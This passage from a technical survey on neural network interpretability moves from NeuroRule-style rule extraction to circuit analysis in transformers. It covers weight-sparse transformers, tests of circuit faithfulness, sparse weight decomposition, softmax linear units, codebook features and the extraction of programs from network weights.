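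Hooker and colleagues also tested their ImageNet networks on images with 16 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, and on 7,500 unaltered photographs that other researchers had selected because they mislead classifiers. Pruned networks were more sensitive to these inputs than unpruned ones, and the difference grew with the level of pruning. This suggests that a pruned network will differ more from an unconstrained one on unfamiliar data than on the usual test set, though the experiments did not involve extracted rules.

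### Changing the inputs that the rules omit

A rule set that does not mention an attribute implies that changing this attribute alone never changes the class. One can test this on the unconstrained network. For instance, the rules for Function 2 do not mention the make of a person's car, so one could change only the make in 1,000 records and see whether the network classifies any of them differently.

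Suppose the network's class changes for 30 people when their car make is altered. The rules omit car make, so they give each person the same class before and after, and must disagree with the network on at least one record of each pair. That makes at least 30 disagreements among the 2,000 original and altered records. If the network's class never changes, the omission is harmless on these records, even if the network still has many small weights on car make. Setiono and Liu's claim about redundancy predicts this result.

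The outcome is harder to predict for overlapping inputs. The unconstrained network may use both the salary bit for 75,000 and the commission bits, while the pruned network kept only a commission bit. Changing commission and salary separately would show which of them affects the unconstrained network's classification. If changing either one alone changes the class for some people, a rule based only on commission leaves out part of what the network does.

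The test should also change the attributes that the rules mention. Suppose a rule requires an age under 40. If changing a person's age from 39 to 41 changes the class the rules assign, it should also change the class the network assigns. If only omitted attributes were changed, a rule set could pass simply because the network's output rarely changes.

Changing one attribute at a time can miss effects that appear only when two attributes change together. For example, the network might ignore the car unless the loan is also large. Testing every combination is possible only for small networks. Thrun's interval method can sometimes prove that no change to the omitted inputs within a given range alters the class. But it fails to prove some correct rules, because it analyses the layers separately, which makes its ranges wider than necessary.

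### The same outputs from different hidden units

All six steps concern the relation between inputs and outputs. Even perfect fidelity on every possible input would not show that two models reach their answers in the same way. Two invented networks for exclusive-or make this clear:

- In network P, one hidden unit is on if at least one input is 1, and the other is on if both are. The output is on if the first unit is on and the second is off.
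- In network Q, one hidden unit is on if only x₁ is 1, and the other is on if only x₂ is 1. The output is on if either unit is on.

The two networks give the same output for every input. They differ when someone forces a hidden unit off:

| Inputs x₁x₂ | Output of either network | Output of P with "both are 1" forced off | Output of Q with "only x₂ is 1" forced off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
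| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule "the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1" has 100% fidelity to both networks but does not describe the hidden units of either. Zhou recommends fidelity for people who want to understand the working mechanism of a trained network, but fidelity measures only whether the rules predict the network's answers. That is enough for a user who wants to know which applicants a lender's network would refuse, but not for one who wants to predict what will happen when someone edits the network's weights or removes a hidden unit.

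NeuroRule's intermediate rules refer to hidden units. A rule such as "hidden unit 2 is at 1 if age is 40 or over" describes the inside of the discretised network, and one can check it by listing the inputs. Substitution then eliminates the hidden units from the final rules. If someone presents these final rules as an account of the network's inner workings, Kolen's objection to reading an automaton as an explanation of a recurrent network applies to them.

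Testing whether an unconstrained network has the same internal steps requires finding a unit, or a group of units, that computes what hidden unit 2 computes. Suppose some unit appears to respond to whether a person is at least 40. One could run the network on the data for a 45-year-old but replace that unit's activation with the one it has for an otherwise identical 35-year-old. If the unit carries the information about age, the output should change to what it would be for the 35-year-old. If the output hardly changes, the information also reaches it through other units.

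In a distributed representation, age may affect all four hidden units, so replacing one activation would have only part of the effect. One would have to replace several at once, but replacing all four would always succeed, because the output depends on nothing else. The test is informative only if the replaced units or combinations of units carry no other information about the person, such as salary. NeuroRule does not map the units of its pruned network to such units or combinations in a network trained without a penalty.

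## The same approach in transformers

A transformer is the neural network behind current language models. It divides text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and predicts the next token at each position. For every position it holds a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP block, which works like the hidden layer in NeuroRule but is applied separately at each position.

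A circuit is a small set of units and connections inside such a network that carries out a particular task. Circuits are hard to read in an ordinary transformer, which researchers call dense, for the same reason that NeuroRule's networks were hard to read before pruning: nearly every unit connects to nearly every number in the list. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) responded by changing the network before trying to read it, as some researchers had in the 1990s.

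### A limit in place of a penalty

NeuroRule charges the network for its weights. Gao and colleagues instead limit how many weights can differ from zero. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way, to lower the cross-entropy of the next-token predictions.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest magnitudes and set the others to zero.

At first the limit allows every weight to be nonzero. It tightens steadily over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A second, milder limit allows about a quarter of activations to be nonzero.

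Suppose four weights are 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 after an update, and only two can stay nonzero. The last two are set to zero. The next update still applies to them, so either can return, but only if that single step makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving weight. Weights that are larger early in training are therefore probably much more likely to survive, as they were under Blasig's cutoff.

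This method produces exact zeros, which Setiono's penalty rarely does. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights. It gave slightly higher losses than the hard limit at every level of sparsity, and a strong penalty often drove all the weights to zero, as Weigend and colleagues had seen. The hard limit also produced dead units, so the training procedure is designed to leave each unit at least four nonzero weights.

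With the model's total size fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of a dense model of similar ability, in both training and use. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. The researchers expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao also called having to train a new model a downside, but one they accept because it makes the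 circuits so clean.

### One circuit for each task

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Another is to follow a variable name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

They pruned the trained model separately for each task. A node is a single unit, an attention channel, or a single number that a block takes from the residual stream or adds to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node gets an on/off switch, and an optimiser looks for the setting of the switches that minimises

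task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

This has the same form as E + λP, but the model's weights stay fixed. A node that is off always outputs its average over the training text. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

At equal task loss, circuits from a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model with similar overall loss. Part of this gap comes from counting edges instead of nodes. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them by definition, while a sparse model may have only a few.

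The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two units in the first MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark:

| Token | Unit that detects quotation marks | Unit that separates the two types |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quotation mark | positive | positive |
| Opening single quotation mark | positive | negative |

One attention head completes the computation. It gives each earlier position a weight based on how well a number there (the key) matches a number at the current position (the query), then takes the weighted average of a third number (the value). The key comes from the first unit and the value from the second. The head's output therefore comes mostly from the opening quotation mark, and the sign of that output determines which mark closes the string.

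Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary for their tasks. A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with every node outside the circuit switched off, and the pruning ensures that it can. A circuit is necessary if the model fails when only the circuit's nodes are switched off. Switching off these few nodes severely damaged performance.

They worked out in detail how the circuits for three tasks operate, which took a researcher about a day per task. They had chosen these three because they looked simple. Even so, the description of the string circuit is slightly simplified, since it treats the head's query as constant. Fixing the query raised the loss on general Python code by 0.000026, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147, so the simplification loses about a sixth of what the head contributes.

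### How far the comparison with NeuroRule goes

Both methods train a network under a constraint that favours few connections, then remove the parts a task does not need, so that the result is short enough for a person to write out. Neither shows whether an unconstrained network would have learned the same thing. The dense model in the comparison of circuit sizes is a separate network with a similar loss, so the sparse circuits do not describe it.

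The differences in scale and coverage are large. The Function 2 network had 356 weights before pruning, and its four rules and a default classify every possible record. A weight-sparse transformer can have millions of nonzero weights, and the 20 circuits cover only a tiny part of what it predicts. In the string circuit, the two units and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, and the other 32 presumably matter for other text.

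A circuit also differs from a rule set because it specifies the steps by which the network reaches its answer. The string circuit could easily be turned into two if-then rules, one for each type of quotation mark, but those rules would omit the units and the attention head, just as NeuroRule's last step discards the hidden units. Describing the network with a circuit is therefore a stronger claim than describing it with rules, and high fidelity between inputs and outputs cannot establish that the network uses those particular steps.

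### Circuits that misdescribe the sparse model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested this claim on small models trained on children's stories. Drori counted nodes instead of edges and largely reproduced the main result. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks. On a third task, two of the three sparse models did, by a smaller margin.

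However, pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task. Drori asked for the word "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name. About 30 nodes were enough to get this right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the optimiser's choice of which nodes to switch off can apparently create behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

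Pruning also changed the function of some nodes. One node distinguished questions from statements in a pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on the sentence type. In another circuit, an attention head weighted every position equally, although in the full model it concentrated on the name.

The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, where the final pronoun refers to the first. In the sentences used for pruning, one name was always male and the other female. Two rules therefore fit equally well:

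| First name | Second name | Correct pronoun | "Match the first name" | "Opposite of the second name" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male | female | him | him | him |
| female | male | her | her | her |
| male | male | him | him | her |
| female | female | her | her | him |

The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied only on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the runs reached the required loss. Many of those circuits followed only the second rule and were almost always wrong on the last two rows. NeuroRule had the same problem with commission and salary, but its pruned network was itself wrong, whereas here the full model is mostly right and the circuit misrepresents it.

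One cause is that transformers rescale the residual stream before the final prediction. With most nodes off, the stream is smaller, so rescaling magnifies the contributions that remain. When Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same quality, and they were not always more faithful.

These results do not apply directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set disabled nodes to zero instead of to their average. Using averages would have produced a circuit of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, and Drori suspects that circuits found this way would have been more faithful. Drori attributes these results to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. A commenter on the post suggested a harder test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to disable and the circuit must work whatever the choice.

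Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. It requires that performance not suffer when one swaps any two values of a node if the explanation treats those values as equivalent, or when one gives any supposedly irrelevant node a value it takes on other text. In their early experiments, even the second requirement was much harder to meet than the test with averages.

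### A failure that dense models share

One circuit did predict mistakes in the full model. To close a Python list, the model has to produce one bracket if the list is flat and two if it ends inside a nested list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. An invented cutoff of 0.07 shows how this can go wrong:

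| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | one bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the sparse model. Its errors on long lists also varied with the strength of the channel that holds the average. These results are better evidence for the circuit than its low loss on the original task, because nobody had used these inputs to find it.

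Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, which is some evidence that they also use an average. But long lists may be hard for other reasons, for instance because the opening brackets are further away. Stronger evidence would be a quantity in the dense model that shrinks as the list grows and that corrects the prediction when restored.

Gao and colleagues also compared the losses of sparse and dense models token by token. Tokens that were hard for a sparse model were largely hard for a dense one, and the correlation was about as strong as between two dense models with different random starts. But this could mean only that some tokens, such as rare variable names, are hard to predict by any method.

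### Bridges to an existing dense model

To connect a sparse model to a particular dense one, Gao and colleagues train the sparse model together with a set of bridges. The dense model already exists and does not change. Before each attention or MLP block, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back. The training adds up four kinds of loss:

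- the sparse model's ordinary next-token loss
- the error in converting activations, in both directions
- the difference from the dense model's predictions when the dense model processes the text up to some block and the sparse model takes over
- the same difference when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes

A model with four layers has eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to assign the blocks to one model or the other. The losses cover only the assignments that switch between the models once.

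If all these losses were zero, the two models would hold equivalent information before every block, at least on the training text. But the losses do not enforce the same computation inside a block, so a sparse block could reach the same result through different intermediate steps, as networks P and Q do for exclusive-or. In practice the losses are not zero, so some of what the dense model does may have no counterpart in the sparse one.

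The results are preliminary. In a bridged sparse model, Gao and colleagues picked a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They worked out how its activation would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted, converted that change through the bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second channel, which marks lines that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

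These experiments show that a combination of activations in the dense model affects its choice of quotation mark and that the bridge can find this combination, but not that the dense model computes it with two units and one attention head. Training had already rewarded decoders whose output the dense model could use, so some success was to be expected. Two hand-picked channels are also a small sample. A further test would be to use a sparse circuit to predict which parts of the dense model are necessary, then disable those parts.

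### Explaining individual weights

Finding a circuit requires choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked instead when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They analysed four existing models without changing them. Two were weight-sparse (one from Gao and colleagues, one from Drori) and two were dense.

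For each sampled weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to about 100 short conditions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To score a condition, they removed the weight everywhere except where the condition held:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

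Suppose the original loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the condition holds lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. A second test restores the weight only where the condition fails. If that leaves the loss at 2.009, recovery is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the first recovery and 1 minus the second, which are both 0.9 here. A condition passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds for no more than half of all tokens.

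The strictest version of the test requires a reliably high average over ten fresh samples of text:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from MLP blocks. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which does not match the last column. The choice of language model shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

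The conditions resemble the "if" half of a NeuroRule rule, but they specify only when a weight matters, not what it does. Dense models may still have readable parts despite their low rates. Individual weights in them have very small effects, so a single weight may be the wrong thing to explain.

### Sparse factors of a dense matrix

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained dense model and approximates a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, that are mostly zeros. This adds a layer of linear hidden units between W's inputs and outputs. If ten inputs affect ten outputs in fixed proportions, W needs 100 weights, while one hidden unit needs only ten connections in and ten out.

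The fit minimises the error on activations that the model produces, so it is most accurate for common inputs. One can then score the new units and switch them off, as in other circuit methods. Yan and colleagues report that, when the replacements were equally accurate, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from competing methods, and fitting took less than 1% as much data. They applied the method to single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B).

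The original model is unchanged, but the circuit is found in an approximation of it. Yan and colleagues measure how closely this replacement matches the original before pruning it, then compare each circuit with the replacement, and both results are needed to judge how well a circuit describes the original. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors accumulated and they had to retrain the nonzero values on next-token prediction, so the resulting circuits describe a model with new weights.

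Altering the weights or splitting them up may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation in an ordinary language model can be described with as few active MLP units as features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express activations. But a few active units can still have many connections, so this does not make dense circuits as simple as weight-sparse ones.

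### Readable units and hidden features

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) changed the activations instead of the weights. It replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks with one in which a large input to one unit reduces the outputs of the others. The new function multiplies each unit's input x by eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ over all units in the block. With four units, inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 become about 3.8, 0, 0 and 0, while inputs of 2, 2, 2 and 2 become 0.5 each. The function therefore shrinks a concept spread over several units much more than a concept on a single unit.

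In blinded comparisons, more units seemed to match concepts that people could name, and the model performed almost as well. But *Softmax Linear Units* warns that the change may make some features readable by hiding others, making those even harder to interpret. This could happen because a later step rescales the block's output and can make small, spread-out values large again. A forum summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, warns that someone who looked only at the units might wrongly believe they had understood every feature.

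The same worry applies to weight-sparse models. The string circuit is easy to read, but Gao and colleagues found that concepts in more complex tasks were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. A few clean circuits are therefore weak evidence of how readable the rest of the model is.

### From codebooks to programs

Codebook features are the closest counterpart to NeuroRule's discretised activations. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added a list of fixed vectors, called codes, to each layer of trained transformers. The network replaces each activation vector with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction. For example, with k = 1 and the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation vectors (0.9, 0.3) and (9, 3) both become (1, 0), because the choice of code depends only on direction.

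They then continued training the whole model with the codes in place. Fitting the codes with the model's weights fixed worked much worse. The codes therefore describe the retrained model rather than the original.

In one test, Tamkin and colleagues trained small transformers to predict sequences of states from a finite automaton with 100 states. Some codes responded to a single state, with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best individual units. When the researchers swapped the MLP codes for those of another state, the predictions shifted almost entirely to that state. But the model they analysed, which used one code at a time (k = 1), produced valid transitions only 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% for the model without codes. Using 128 codes at once (k = 128) raised this to 95.82%, but that many codes are much harder to interpret than one.

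Accuracy fell less on real text. A model with 410 million parameters predicted 46.68% of tokens correctly with eight codes per attention head, down from 50.52% without codes. This is about as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Activating the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned it from 7.5% to as much as 95%.

Lu and colleagues listed 18 combinations of hidden values, but a transformer has too many combinations of codes to list. Choosing four codes from 2,000 gives about 665 billion possibilities at just one point in the network. Researchers therefore interpret codes one at a time, by looking at the text that activates them.

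Gao and colleagues tried a simpler reduction, in which every node of a pruned circuit takes only two values. This worked for some tasks, but in others some nodes needed more values. For example, one node in the bracket circuit had separate values for no list, a flat list and a nested list. Allowing more nonzero weights generally made it easier to reduce nodes to two values, but it also made circuits larger. González and colleagues had found the same tradeoff in small Boolean networks.

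In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) present the most complete successor to NeuroRule, a method that produces a program. They designed a transformer whose parts become discrete during training. Each part selects its inputs by score, and a temperature controls how strongly the selection favours the highest score. If we ignore the random element in their method, two inputs with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and about 1 and 0 at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as the steeper sigmoids in MLP2LN.

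By the end of training, each attention head copies one value from one earlier position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. Zhang and colleagues then extract the program as follows:

1. Check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest recent value.
2. Search for a short formula that fits each MLP's recorded inputs and outputs.
3. Drop the values that have little weight in the final output.
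4. Work backwards from the output, replacing each remaining value with its formula until only the inputs are left.

The last step is rule substitution, with formulas in place of conditions. On tasks that both methods can handle, the results were comparable to those of an earlier method for recurrent networks. But the tasks are small algorithms, such as finding the parity of the last two bits, and the method needs a specially built network trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues also found that they could steer the network towards different but equivalent programs by changing its architectural constraints. An ordinary transformer trained on the same task has none of those constraints, and might use any of these programs or none of them.
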